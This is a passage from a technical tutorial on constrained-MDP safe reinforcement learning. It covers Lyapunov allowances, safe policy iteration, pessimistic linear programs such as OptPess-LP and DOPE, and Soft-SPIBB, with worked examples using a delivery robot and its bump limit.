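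Larger allowances don't always permit more policies, either. In the changed map, if the allowance is still 0.2 at the first junction and is $M$ at the second, the first shortcut's $Q_L$ is $0.2+M$ above the main route's, so the robot may take that shortcut with probability at most $0.2/(0.2+M)$. With $M=0$, it may take the first shortcut on every trip, which is the best policy and saves 4 minutes. With $M=20$, it may take that shortcut on about 1% of trips. The robot stays safe, but it rarely reaches the junction with the large allowance.

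Chow and colleagues also give a simpler version that requires the same allowance at every state. Since the visits add up to the expected episode length under the baseline, the largest constant allowance is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{d-J_c(\pi_B)}{\sum_s n(s)}.$$

They suggest dividing by the maximum length $T$ instead if the expected length is expensive to compute. Their learning algorithms use a constant allowance.

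The constant allowance resembles an equal share per step but can be considerably less strict. In the grid world, a baseline that never touches an obstacle leaves all 5 permitted crossings unused. If the baseline reaches the goal after 40 moves on average, the allowance is $5/40=0.125$ crossings per move, five times the equal share.

The method can also handle unavoidable risk. If every route through the second junction carries 0.15 expected bumps, equal shares rule out every policy. A baseline that accepts those bumps is still within the limit, so the Lyapunov method can start from it and has 0.05 of slack to allocate.

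Using the expected length has the side effect of restricting actions that lead to longer paths. Suppose an action in the grid world leads to a state from which the baseline needs ten more moves than usual. Those moves add $10\times0.125=1.25$ of allowance to the action's $Q_L$, so the agent may take the action with probability at most 0.1, even if the detour has no obstacles.

Discounting removes this side effect. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, work with runs that have no final step and use the constant allowance

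$$\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(d-J_c(\pi_B)\big).$$

The discounted allowances from any state onwards then add up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so $Q_L$ differs from the baseline's ordinary $Q_c$ only by a constant. The constraint reduces to a limit on the average cost advantage at each state:

$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,A_c^{\pi_B}(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\big(d-J_c(\pi_B)\big).$$

Sikchi and colleagues interpret this as tolerating a fixed extra cost over the baseline at every time step. Safety in this case follows directly from the performance-difference identity. Every policy's discounted visits sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total cost increases by at most $d-J_c(\pi_B)$.

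### The second linear program

Once the allowances and $Q_L$ are fixed, the algorithm improves the policy separately at each state. It solves

$$\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\ \sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q_r^{\pi_B}(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\big)Q_L(s,a)\le\varepsilon(s),$$

where the variables are the action probabilities at that state. The program has one variable per action, whereas the exact LP for a CMDP has one for every state-action pair in the whole problem.

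The constraint limits only changes that raise the expected cost. Suppose a state has three actions with $Q_L$ values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7, the baseline always takes the first, and the allowance is 0.1. The agent may switch entirely to the second action, because that lowers the expected cost. If it mixes the third action with the first, it may take the third with probability up to 0.25, since $0.25\times0.4=0.1$. If it mixes the third with the second, it may take the third with probability up to 0.5, because the second action's lower cost leaves more room below the limit of $0.3+0.1=0.4$.

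A limit on total variation applies equally to all of these changes. With the bound that Satija and colleagues use to guarantee feasibility, a robot that takes no shortcuts can raise its probability of taking each shortcut by only 0.025 in its first update. The constant Lyapunov allowance lets it raise that probability from 0 to 0.5 at both junctions in one update. It also lets the robot stop taking shortcuts at once if it later has to.

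Satija and colleagues object that the Lyapunov approach for continuous control needs an LP at every step of policy evaluation, and that replacing the LP with heuristics weakens the theoretical guarantees. The constant allowance largely avoids the first problem because it takes only a single division to compute. The proof of feasibility also still holds, provided that $L$ and $J_c(\pi_B)$ are exact, because it requires only that the allowances be non-negative and fit within the slack, whether or not they solve the first LP.

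### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

Chow and colleagues turn the two programs into a complete algorithm, safe policy iteration, by repeatedly using the latest policy as the next baseline. Given a feasible policy $\pi_k$, each iteration works as follows:

1. Set $\pi_B=\pi_k$, choose the allowances and compute $L$.
2. Compute the reward values $Q_r^{\pi_k}$.
3. Solve the second LP at every state to get $\pi_{k+1}$.

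Every policy in the sequence is feasible. Because $\pi_k$ is feasible, the slack is nonnegative, so setting every allowance to zero satisfies the first LP. The second LP also has a solution, because leaving the action probabilities unchanged makes the left side of its constraint zero. Any solution to the second LP gives a $\pi_{k+1}$ that satisfies the Lyapunov condition at every state, so $\pi_{k+1}$ is feasible and can serve as the next baseline.

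The expected reward also never falls. The old action probabilities were among the options at every state, so the new ones do at least as well:

$$\sum_a\pi_{k+1}(a|s)\,Q_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\ \ge\ \sum_a\pi_k(a|s)\,Q_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)=V_r^{\pi_k}(s).$$

This means that the average reward advantage of $\pi_{k+1}$ over $\pi_k$ is at least zero at every state. By the performance-difference identity,

$$J_r(\pi_{k+1})-J_r(\pi_k)=\sum_{s,a}x^{\pi_{k+1}}(s,a)\,A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\ge 0.$$

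Since the rewards can't increase without bound, they converge. The policies could still move back and forth between equally good solutions. To prevent this, Chow and colleagues add a small strictly curved term to each LP's objective so that the LP has only one solution.

Safe value iteration doesn't wait for a full evaluation of each policy's reward. It keeps one running estimate $Q_k$ and updates it by

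$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\max_{\pi(\cdot|s')\in\mathcal{F}_k(s')}\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q_k(s',a'),$$

where $\mathcal{F}_k(s')$ is the set of action probabilities that satisfy the current Lyapunov condition at $s'$. The maximizing probabilities form the policy $\pi_k$. The algorithm then takes $\pi_k$ as the baseline, computes new allowances and a new $L$, and repeats. It begins with zero allowances, so its first $L$ is the cost value function of the initial feasible policy.

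The proof of feasibility is the same as before, because each policy satisfies a Lyapunov condition built from a feasible policy. Chow and colleagues also prove convergence, but they don't claim that every new policy earns at least as much reward as the last, and a new policy might earn less. Suppose the robot starts from the best policy, which takes only the first shortcut, and sets all its initial reward estimates to zero. Every permitted choice then looks equally good, so the first update might select no shortcuts. This would be safe but would reduce the saving from 4 minutes to 0.

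### Stuck at two and a half minutes

On the original map, a robot that takes no shortcuts passes both junctions once per trip and has no bumps. Its slack is 0.2 and $n(s)=1$ at each junction, so the first LP maximizes $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ subject to $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\le0.2$. Any split of the full 0.2 is optimal. Both routes from the first junction lead to the second, so the later allowance affects them equally, and each shortcut's $Q_L$ is 0.2 above the main route's. The robot may therefore take the first shortcut with probability up to $\varepsilon_1/0.2$ and the second with probability up to $\varepsilon_2/0.2$.

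| Allowance at first junction | Allowance at second junction | Chance of taking first shortcut | Chance of taking second shortcut | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three rows have the same objective value in the first LP, because its objective doesn't include the reward. A solver that returns a corner of the permitted region will return either the best or the worst of the three policies, depending on how it breaks ties. Chow and colleagues add the curved term mainly to break ties and suggest entropy as an example, but entropy favours even splits, so it selects the middle row, not the best one.

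The policy in the middle row has 0.2 expected bumps, which leaves no slack for the next iteration. Both allowances are zero, so neither probability can rise. To reach the best policy, the robot would have to give up the second shortcut and use the freed allowance at the first junction. But the second LP maximizes reward at each junction separately, and giving up a shortcut only loses reward at that junction. Safe policy iteration therefore stays at 2.5 minutes forever, the same result as equal shares.

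The result also depends on the baseline. A baseline that takes the first shortcut on half its trips and never takes the second averages 0.1 bumps per trip, which leaves 0.1 of slack. A constant allowance of 0.05 at each junction raises the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The robot then saves 3.25 minutes, and later updates can't improve on this because no slack is left.

The problem of choosing the allowances and the policy together to maximize the reward is not a linear program. $Q_L$ depends on the allowances, and the constraint multiplies it by the action probabilities, so the combined problem contains products of unknowns. Chow and colleagues keep both problems linear by setting the allowances first and then choosing the policy. The allowances therefore have to be set without knowing where taking risk would yield the most reward.

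### The conditions for finding the best policy

Chow and colleagues do prove that their approach can find an optimal policy $\pi^*$ under certain conditions. The proof starts from the fact that the right allowances always exist. If

$$\varepsilon(s)=\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\big)\,Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a),$$

then the function $L$ built from the baseline is exactly the cost value function of $\pi^*$. (The appendix prints this with the opposite sign, which does no harm because the proof uses only a bound on its size.) For the robot that takes no shortcuts, the formula gives 0.2 at the first junction and 0 at the second, the split that saves 4 minutes. Unfortunately, it requires knowing the optimal policy in advance, and the values it gives can be negative.

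The theorem therefore replaces these allowances with an upper bound on their size,

$$\varepsilon^*(s)=2\,T\,c_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s),\pi_B(\cdot|s)\big),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. These larger allowances have to fit within the slack. The proof ensures this with the same bound that Satija and colleagues place on each update, applied here to the distance between the baseline and the optimum:

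$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s),\pi_B(\cdot|s)\big)\le\frac{d-J_c(\pi_B)}{2\,T^2c_{\max}}.$$

If this and a second condition, discussed below, both hold, the policies that satisfy the Lyapunov condition include $\pi^*$, and value iteration restricted to those policies finds the best reward. Chow and colleagues describe this as the first result to connect optimality in CMDPs with Bellman's principle of optimality, the idea behind ordinary dynamic programming. They also acknowledge that checking whether a baseline qualifies is hard, because it requires a good estimate of the baseline's distance from the unknown optimum.

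The permitted distance is tiny. With a limit of 5, episodes of up to 200 steps, a cost of 1 per obstacle and a baseline that never touches one, it is

$$\frac{5}{2\times 200^2}=0.0000625.$$

At every state, the baseline must agree with the optimal policy on all but 1/16,000 of the probability. If both policies are deterministic, they must be identical.

The condition also implies something stronger. By the performance-difference identity, the extra cost of $\pi^*$ comes from at most $T$ visits. At each visit, it shifts at most the permitted probability between actions whose expected costs differ by at most $Tc_{\max}$. So

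$$J_c(\pi^*)-J_c(\pi_B)\ \le\ T\cdot Tc_{\max}\cdot\frac{d-J_c(\pi_B)}{2\,T^2c_{\max}}=\frac{d-J_c(\pi_B)}{2}.$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ can use no more than half the baseline's slack, so if the baseline has any slack, $\pi^*$ is strictly inside the safety limit. A CMDP is a linear program in the occupancy measure, and removing a constraint that isn't tight at an optimum of a linear program can't improve the result. $\pi^*$ would therefore also be optimal without any safety limit. If the baseline has no slack, the permitted distance is zero and the baseline is itself optimal. So the theorem never covers the case in which a safety limit reduces the best obtainable reward and the baseline can still be improved.

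In the delivery example, the best policy uses the full 0.2 bumps, so the only baseline that meets the condition is the best policy itself. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the baseline takes no shortcuts, an allowance of 0.2 at the first junction leads to the best policy, even though the probability there must change by 1 and the condition permits a change of only 0.025.

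The second condition can be even stricter. Let $\bar{D}$ be the largest expected safety cost that any policy can run up from any state. The theorem also requires

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s),\pi_B(\cdot|s)\big)\le\frac{1}{2T}\cdot\frac{Tc_{\max}-\bar{D}}{Tc_{\max}+\bar{D}}.$$

If some policy can incur the maximum cost at every one of the $T$ steps, then $\bar{D}=Tc_{\max}$ and the right side is zero.

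The theorem also doesn't directly cover the algorithms, because it uses the allowances $\varepsilon^*(s)$, whereas safe policy iteration uses the solution of the first LP. The LP's allowances may exclude every optimal policy even when the baseline is close to one, although Chow and colleagues argue that they will permit one once the baseline is close enough. For example, with the robot's limit raised to 1 bump, taking both shortcuts is feasible and optimal. A baseline that takes each shortcut with probability 0.99 has a slack of 0.604 and satisfies both conditions. The first LP again has tied solutions, and it may put all the slack on the first junction. The second junction then has no allowance, so the robot can't raise the probability of the second shortcut from 0.99 to 1. Chow and colleagues accept that neither algorithm is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy, but they report that both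 often come close in practice.

None of this affects safety. Both algorithms keep every policy feasible whether or not the baseline is anywhere near the optimum.

### A multiplier for every state

Solving an LP at every state becomes slow when there are many states and actions. Chow and colleagues approximate the solution by adding an entropy term, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. At a given state, they solve

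$$\max_\pi\ \sum_a\pi(a)\,Q_r(a)-\tau\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q_L(a)\le b,$$

with $b=\sum_a\pi_B(a)Q_L(a)+\varepsilon$. The state is left out of the notation. The constant $\tau>0$ sets the strength of the entropy term, and as it shrinks to zero, the solution approaches that of the original LP.

To solve the problem, put a price $\lambda\ge0$ on $Q_L$ and move the constraint into the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

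$$Q_r(a)-\lambda Q_L(a)-\tau\big(\log\pi(a)+1\big)=\nu,$$

where the constant $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for $\pi(a)$,

$$\pi_\lambda(a)=\frac{\exp\big((Q_r(a)-\lambda Q_L(a))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big((Q_r(a')-\lambda Q_L(a'))/\tau\big)}.$$

Only $\lambda$ is left to find. Substituting $\pi_\lambda$ back in gives the dual function

$$g(\lambda)=\tau\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\frac{Q_r(a)-\lambda Q_L(a)}{\tau}\Big)+\lambda b,$$

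which the algorithm minimizes over $\lambda\ge0$. Its derivative is $b-\sum_a\pi_\lambda(a)Q_L(a)$. If the policy with $\lambda=0$ already meets the constraint, then $\lambda=0$ is the answer. Otherwise the derivative has to be zero, so

$$\sum_a\pi_\lambda(a)\,Q_L(a)=\sum_a\pi_B(a)\,Q_L(a)+\varepsilon.$$

The left side falls as $\lambda$ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of $Q_L$ under $\pi_\lambda$ divided by $\tau$, so binary search finds the multiplier unless the allowance is zero and the baseline already takes only the actions with the lowest $Q_L$. In that case no finite multiplier is large enough, and the agent should restrict itself to those actions.

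The corresponding condition in Appendix E.1 of Chow and colleagues has a sign error. It sets the sum of the two sides to zero, where differentiating their own dual function gives the difference. The printed version can't be right, because safety costs and allowances are never negative. Every term in the sum is therefore at least zero, and the equation has no solution unless they all vanish. The error carries over into the equation that the appendix derives from it by substituting $z=e^{-\lambda}$. The corrected version, in reward notation, is

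$$\sum_a\big(Q_L(a)-b\big)\,e^{Q_r(a)/\tau}\,z^{Q_L(a)/\tau}=0.$$

The formula for the policy doesn't contain the error, but code that copied the printed equation would search for a root that doesn't exist.

At the first junction, with an allowance of 0.1 and a baseline that takes no shortcuts, $Q_L$ is 0.2 for the main route and 0.4 for the shortcut. The right side of the correct condition is $0.2+0.1=0.3$, so the robot takes the shortcut half the time. The two actions are equally likely only if $4-0.2\lambda=0$, so $\lambda=20$ minutes per bump. At the second junction, the same calculation gives $1-0.2\lambda=0$, so $\lambda=5$.

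An ordinary Lagrangian method uses one multiplier for the whole problem. With any multiplier between 5 and 20 minutes per bump, it takes the first shortcut but not the second, which is the best policy. With separate constraints, the multipliers differ from state to state, and the difference measures the time lost because of how the slack is split. Moving allowance from the second junction to the first would save another 15 minutes per bump, so moving 0.1 bumps would save 1.5 minutes and raise the total saving from 2.5 minutes to 4. The second LP produces these multipliers, but the first LP doesn't use them when it sets the next allowances.

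## Linear programs built from cautious estimates

Safe policy iteration can get stuck because it fixes each state's allowance before determining where risk brings the most reward. A linear program over occupancy measures avoids this by optimizing the policy in every state at once, with the true limit rather than a surrogate as its constraint. A learning agent has to estimate the transition probabilities, so several algorithms use deliberately high estimates of the safety cost in the program.

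### The exact program for a known model

Take episodes of $T$ steps that begin in state $s_0$, and let $x_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x\ge 0}\quad &\sum_{t,s,a}x_t(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad &\sum_{t,s,a}x_t(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,\\
&\sum_a x_0(s,a)=\mathbf{1}\{s=s_0\}\ \text{ for every } s,\\
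&\sum_a x_t(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,x_{t-1}(s',a')\ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } t\ge1.
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint is the safety limit. The second puts the agent in $s_0$ at the start. The third is the flow constraint, which makes the probability of being in $s$ at step $t$ equal the probability of arriving there from the step before. As before, dividing each state's entries by their sum recovers the policy, now separately at each step:

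$$\pi_t(a|s)=\frac{x_t(s,a)}{\sum_b x_t(s,b)}.$$

If the agent never reaches $s$ at step $t$, the denominator is zero and any action will do.

The program is exact because its solutions correspond to policies. Every policy produces a table $x$ that satisfies the start and flow constraints. Conversely, the policy recovered from any such table produces that same table. The two tables match at step 0. If they match at step $t-1$, the flow constraint gives the right probability for each state at step $t$, and the recovery rule divides that probability correctly among the actions. A policy and its table have the same reward and cost, so the best table gives the best feasible policy.

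On the changed map, where the second junction lies on the first shortcut, the expected number of bumps was $0.2p+0.2pq$. The program replaces the product $pq$ with a variable $v$, the probability that the robot takes the second shortcut. If $u$ is the probability that it takes the first, the problem is to maximize $4u+v$ subject to $0.2u+0.2v\le0.2$ and $0\le v\le u\le1$. The condition $v\le u$ comes from the flow constraint, since the robot can't take the second shortcut more often than it reaches the second junction. The solution is $u=1$ and $v=0$, which saves 4 minutes.

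### High estimates for cost

An agent that doesn't know $P$ can estimate it by counting. $\hat P(s'|s,a)$ is the share of its visits to $(s,a)$ that led to $s'$, and $\hat c(s,a)$ is the average cost it observed there. After $n$ visits, the margins of error are roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Using these estimates directly in the linear program would be risky, because the solution would favour actions that happen to look safer in the data than they are.

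Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, raise the cost of each action by its margin of error. In simplified notation, their pessimistic estimate is

$$\bar c(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)+m_c(s,a)+T\,m_P(s,a),$$

where $m_c$ is the margin for the cost and $m_P$ is the sum of the margins for the transition probabilities. Each step costs at most 1, so landing in an unexpected state can change the remaining cost by at most $T$, which explains the factor of $T$.

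The safety proof compares the same policy in the true and estimated models. Let $\hat x^\pi$ be the occupancy measure that $\pi$ would have if $\hat P$ were correct. Then

$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_{t,s,a}\hat x_t^\pi(s,a)\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s,a)-\hat P(s'|s,a)\big)V_{c,t+1}^\pi(s')\Big],$$

where $V_{c,t+1}^\pi(s')$ is the true expected cost from step $t+1$ onwards. If every estimate is within its margin, the bracket is at most $\bar c(s,a)$. Any policy that satisfies $\sum\hat x^\pi\bar c\le d$ is therefore feasible in the real environment.

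Unlike the performance-difference identity, this formula uses visits in the estimated model, which a planner can compute for any policy, however different from the old one.

Suppose the delivery robot is back on the original map and estimates the chance of a bump on each shortcut at $0.2\pm0.05$. The main route is known to have no bumps. The cautious program uses the upper estimate of 0.25 bumps per shortcut, so the limit becomes $0.25p+0.25q\le0.2$, or $p+q\le0.8$. The best solution takes the first shortcut on 80% of trips, never takes the second, and saves 3.2 minutes on average. The expected number of bumps per trip is then 0.16 if the true chance is 0.2, and exactly 0.2 if the true chance is 0.25. Four times as much data would halve the margin, which would let the robot take the first shortcut on 89% of trips and save about 3.6 minutes.

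### Bonuses for reward

Pessimism alone can stop an agent from learning. Suppose the robot knows the second shortcut's bump chance to within 0.01 but has hardly tried the first, so its cautious estimates are 0.21 for the second and 0.9 for the first. By these estimates, the second shortcut saves $1/0.21\approx4.8$ minutes per bump and the first saves $4/0.9\approx4.4$. The program therefore uses the whole limit on the second shortcut, and the robot never collects the data that would show the first to be much better.

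Liu and colleagues therefore add a bonus to the reward of actions with wide margins. In the example, a bonus of half a minute raises the first shortcut's ratio to $4.5/0.9=5$. The robot now takes that shortcut on about 22% of its trips, still within the cautious limit, and the shortcut's margin begins to shrink.

The bonus has to be large when the baseline has little slack. To see why, let $g=d-J_c(\pi_B)$ be the slack, and suppose that pessimism adds $u_B$ to the cost of the baseline and $u^*$ to the cost of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The optimal policy may look unsafe under the raised costs. But the agent could flip a weighted coin before each episode, following $\pi^*$ with probability $\alpha$ and the baseline otherwise. This mixture meets the cautious limit if

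$$\alpha u^*\le(1-\alpha)(g-u_B).$$

If $\alpha$ is as large as possible, the two sides are equal. Compared with $\pi^*$, the mixture loses at most $(1-\alpha)T$ in reward, since each step's reward is at most 1. A bonus of $b$ times the added cost adds at least $b\alpha u^*=b(1-\alpha)(g-u_B)$, which offsets the loss if $b\ge T/(g-u_B)$.

The cautious program then has a solution whose optimistic reward is at least the true optimum, even though the program may exclude $\pi^*$. Once $u_B$ is below half the slack, $b=2T/g$ is enough. Liu and colleagues use $4T/g$ times the margin, because a pessimistic estimate can exceed the true cost by up to twice its margin.

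### Running the baseline until the program has a solution

Early in learning, the margins can be so wide that no policy satisfies the cautious limit, not even the baseline that the agent has been told is safe. Both OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues, and *DOPE* therefore assume a known baseline that is strictly safe (its cost is below $d$) and run it until the program has a solution. OptPess-LP ends this phase when the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and $d$.

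Suppose the delivery robot starts with no data, only the bound that a junction causes at most one bump. The bump-free baseline then has a pessimistic cost of 2 bumps, ten times the limit of 0.2. The robot follows it anyway and collects data on the main route. Once the margin there has shrunk to 0.05 per junction, the baseline's pessimistic cost is 0.1, which leaves 0.1 for exploration. The program still counts one bump for every use of the first shortcut, so taking it adds $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$ to the pessimistic cost. The robot may therefore try the shortcut on up to $0.1/0.95$, or about 11%, of its trips.

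The baseline only has to run until it looks safe enough under the cautious estimates for the linear program to allow small departures from it. Those departures supply the data on parts of the environment that the baseline doesn't visit.

### What OptPess-LP and DOPE guarantee

Both algorithms apply to problems with finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step. Their guarantees hold with high probability over all of learning. If the margins contain the true values, the policies in all $K$ episodes are feasible. For OptPess-LP, this happens with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the user chooses $\delta$.

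The price of learning is the reward regret, the total shortfall from the best feasible policy over the $K$ episodes. With $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, the leading term of OptPess-LP's regret is

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{T^3}{g}\sqrt{|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|K}\Big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The shortfall per episode shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes. Halving the slack of the baseline doubles this term.

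DOPE is also optimistic about the transition probabilities. It keeps a set of models that fit the data and lets the planner choose a policy together with whichever model in the set is most favourable. This seems to require multiplying unknown visits by unknown probabilities, but the same change of variables helps again. The program uses $z_t(s,a,s')$, the probability of being in $s$, taking $a$ and moving to $s'$. The model's margins become the linear constraints

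$$\big(\hat P(s'|s,a)-m(s'|s,a)\big)\sum_y z_t(s,a,y)\ \le\ z_t(s,a,s')\ \le\ \big(\hat P(s'|s,a)+m(s'|s,a)\big)\sum_y z_t(s,a,y).$$

The solution gives both the policy and the chosen model, but the program is larger because it has a variable for every combination of state, action, next state and step.

The planner can safely choose a favourable model because the safety cost still includes the penalty $T\,m_P$, and *DOPE* proves that moving from the chosen model back to the true one raises the expected cost by at most that penalty. Every policy is again feasible, here with probability at least $1-5\delta$. The regret bound has $|\mathcal S|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|}$ in place of OptPess-LP's $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|^3|\mathcal A|}$, an improvement by a factor of $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$.

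Liu and colleagues also cover the case where a strictly safe policy exists but the agent doesn't know one. Their algorithm for this case replaces the linear program with a Lagrange multiplier and a temporary tightening of the limit. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs, but under a weaker definition of violation. They add up $J_c(\pi_k)-d$ over all episodes before taking the maximum with zero, so cautious episodes can cancel unsafe ones, which can't happen with cost regret. They acknowledge that the algorithm breaks the limit in early episodes.

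### How long caution lasts in practice

Liu and colleagues report no experiments. *DOPE* tests both algorithms in simulation, averaging results over 20 runs. In one task, a wireless base station sends packets to a media player with a buffer of up to 20 packets. At each step, fast service delivers a packet with probability 0.9 and slow service with probability 0.1. The agent tries to keep the buffer from running empty but may use fast service for at most 5 of the 10 steps on average. The baseline uses a fifth of that limit.

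Neither OptPess-LP nor DOPE broke the limit, whereas an algorithm that was optimistic about both reward and cost broke it heavily. But OptPess-LP was still losing reward at a constant rate when the test ended. DOPE lost reward at a constant rate for a shorter period, and then its regret grew only as $\sqrt K$. In another small task, OptPess-LP also kept running the baseline for a long time. DOPE did modestly better with less conservative baselines.

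The formula for OptPess-LP's margins goes a long way to explain the delay. After $n$ visits to a state and action at a given step, the penalty is

$$(1+T|\mathcal S|)\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{16|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|TK}{\delta}}.$$

With 21 buffer levels, 2 actions, 10 steps, $\delta=0.01$ and 100 million planned episodes, this comes to about $1{,}246/\sqrt n$. The baseline's slack is 4, so its ten penalties must add up to less than 2, or 0.2 per step. That requires about 39 million visits to each state and action the baseline uses, at every step.

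DOPE's margins depend on how variable each transition is. In this task, the buffer can only gain a packet, lose one or stay the same, and the same calculation gives about 300,000 visits. The paper attributes DOPE's performance to its optimism about the model. But the experiments used each algorithm's original margins, so they can't separate the effect of optimism from that of tighter margins.

### Too many states for a linear program

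Even good margins don't help if the program is too large to solve. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, extend zero-violation learning to large state spaces by assuming that the transition probabilities are linear in $F$ known features of the state and action:

$$P(s'|s,a)=\mu(s')^\top\phi(s,a).$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is the known list of features and $\mu(s')$ is unknown. Data from one state help predict what happens in others, so the amount of data needed depends on $F$ instead of the number of states. But the occupancy-measure program would still need variables for every state. An ordinary Lagrangian method doesn't fit either, because the algorithm clips its value estimates to keep them within a sensible range, and clipped values are not linear in the occupancy measure.

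Kitamura and colleagues drop the linear program and search over a family of policies with a single adjustable number $\lambda$. Restated for a safety cost, these policies are

$$\pi_\lambda(a|s)\propto\exp\Big(\frac{\bar Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,\bar Q_c(s,a)}{\kappa}\Big),$$

where $\bar Q_r$ is an optimistic estimate of reward with its bonuses, $\bar Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of cost, and $\kappa$ controls how random the policy is. The formula resembles the one that Chow and colleagues use at each state, but here one $\lambda$ applies everywhere.

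In each episode, the algorithm first computes the policy for a large preset value of $\lambda$. If that policy fails the pessimistic cost check, the agent runs the baseline. Otherwise the algorithm tries $\lambda=0$ and runs the resulting policy if it passes. If the policy for $\lambda=0$ fails, the algorithm repeatedly halves the interval between a failing value and a passing value, then runs the policy at the passing end. With exact values, raising $\lambda$ could only make the policy safer. With estimates this isn't guaranteed, but safety doesn't depend on it, because the agent runs only the baseline or a policy that has passed the check.

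The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and doesn't depend on the number of states. Kitamura and colleagues contrast this with an earlier algorithm for the same setting that had a running time growing as $K^T$ and could still break the limit. Their analysis assumes that the reward and safety cost are known and that the linear model is exactly right.

| Algorithm | How it finds a policy | Leading term of reward regret | Episodes on the baseline |
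|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Linear program | $\frac{T^3}{g}\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^3\lvert\mathcal A\rvert K}$ | $T^4\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^3\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/\min(g,g^2)$ |
| DOPE | Larger linear program | $\frac{T^3}{g}\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal A\rvert K}$ | $T^4\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/g^2$ |
| Kitamura and colleagues | Search over $\lambda$ | $\frac{T^4}{g}\sqrt{F^5K}$ | $T^4F^3/g^2$ |

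All entries leave out constants and logarithms. Kitamura and colleagues also list a newer bound for finite problems, by Yu and colleagues, that reduces DOPE's $T^3$ to $T^{2.5}$. All these bounds divide the main term by the baseline's slack. A lower bound for one-step problems shows that some dependence on slack is unavoidable, but Kitamura and colleagues say it is an open question whether the slack must affect the term that grows with $\sqrt K$.

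### Improving a policy from a fixed dataset

Unlike an agent that keeps collecting data, a hospital that wants to improve its treatments from past records can't wait for its margins to shrink. If its doctors rarely choose a treatment, the records may contain very few examples of it, and the estimated model can make it look excellent by chance.

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, address this for reward alone. An earlier method, SPIBB, copies the baseline's action probabilities wherever the dataset has too few examples and optimizes the rest. A state-action pair just below the threshold can't change at all, while one just above it can change completely. Soft-SPIBB gives each state a budget $\eta$ for policy change and charges more for changes to poorly known actions:

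$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\big|\le\eta.$$

The error $e(s,a)$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of examples of the pair $(s,a)$ in the dataset. Suppose a state has two actions with errors 0.1 and 0.5, and the budget is 0.3. Moving probability $z$ from one action to the other changes both probabilities by $z$, which uses $0.1z+0.5z=0.6z$ of the budget, so the agent can move at most 0.5. If both errors were 0.1, the same move would use $0.2z$, and the agent could switch completely. A plain limit on total variation would allow the same shift in both cases.

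The algorithm alternates between computing the reward values $Q_r$ in the estimated model and improving the policy at each state. The improvement step is almost a linear program, except for the absolute values. Nadjahi and colleagues remove them with one extra variable $z(a)$ per action:

$$\max_{\pi,z}\ \sum_a\pi(a|s)Q_r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad -z(a)\le\pi(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\le z(a),\quad\sum_a e(s,a)z(a)\le\eta,$$

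together with the usual requirement that $\pi(\cdot|s)$ be a probability distribution. Each $z(a)$ has to be at least the size of the change. The solver has no reason to make it larger, since that would only use up budget, so the solution is exact.

A faster approximation takes probability away from the action with the lowest value and gives it to the action with the largest gain in value per unit of error. It then repeats this with the next-worst action until the budget runs out or no better action remains. The result always stays within the budget but may not use it in the best way, because the ranking includes only the receiving action's error. Suppose the worst action has an error of 0.2, one alternative gains 1 with an error of 0.1, and another gains 3 with an error of 0.5. The approximation scores the alternatives $1/0.1=10$ and $3/0.5=6$, so it picks the smaller gain. With both errors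 included, the gains per unit of budget are $1/0.3\approx3.3$ and $3/0.7\approx4.3$, so the exact program would favour the larger gain.

### How much loss the Soft-SPIBB guarantee allows

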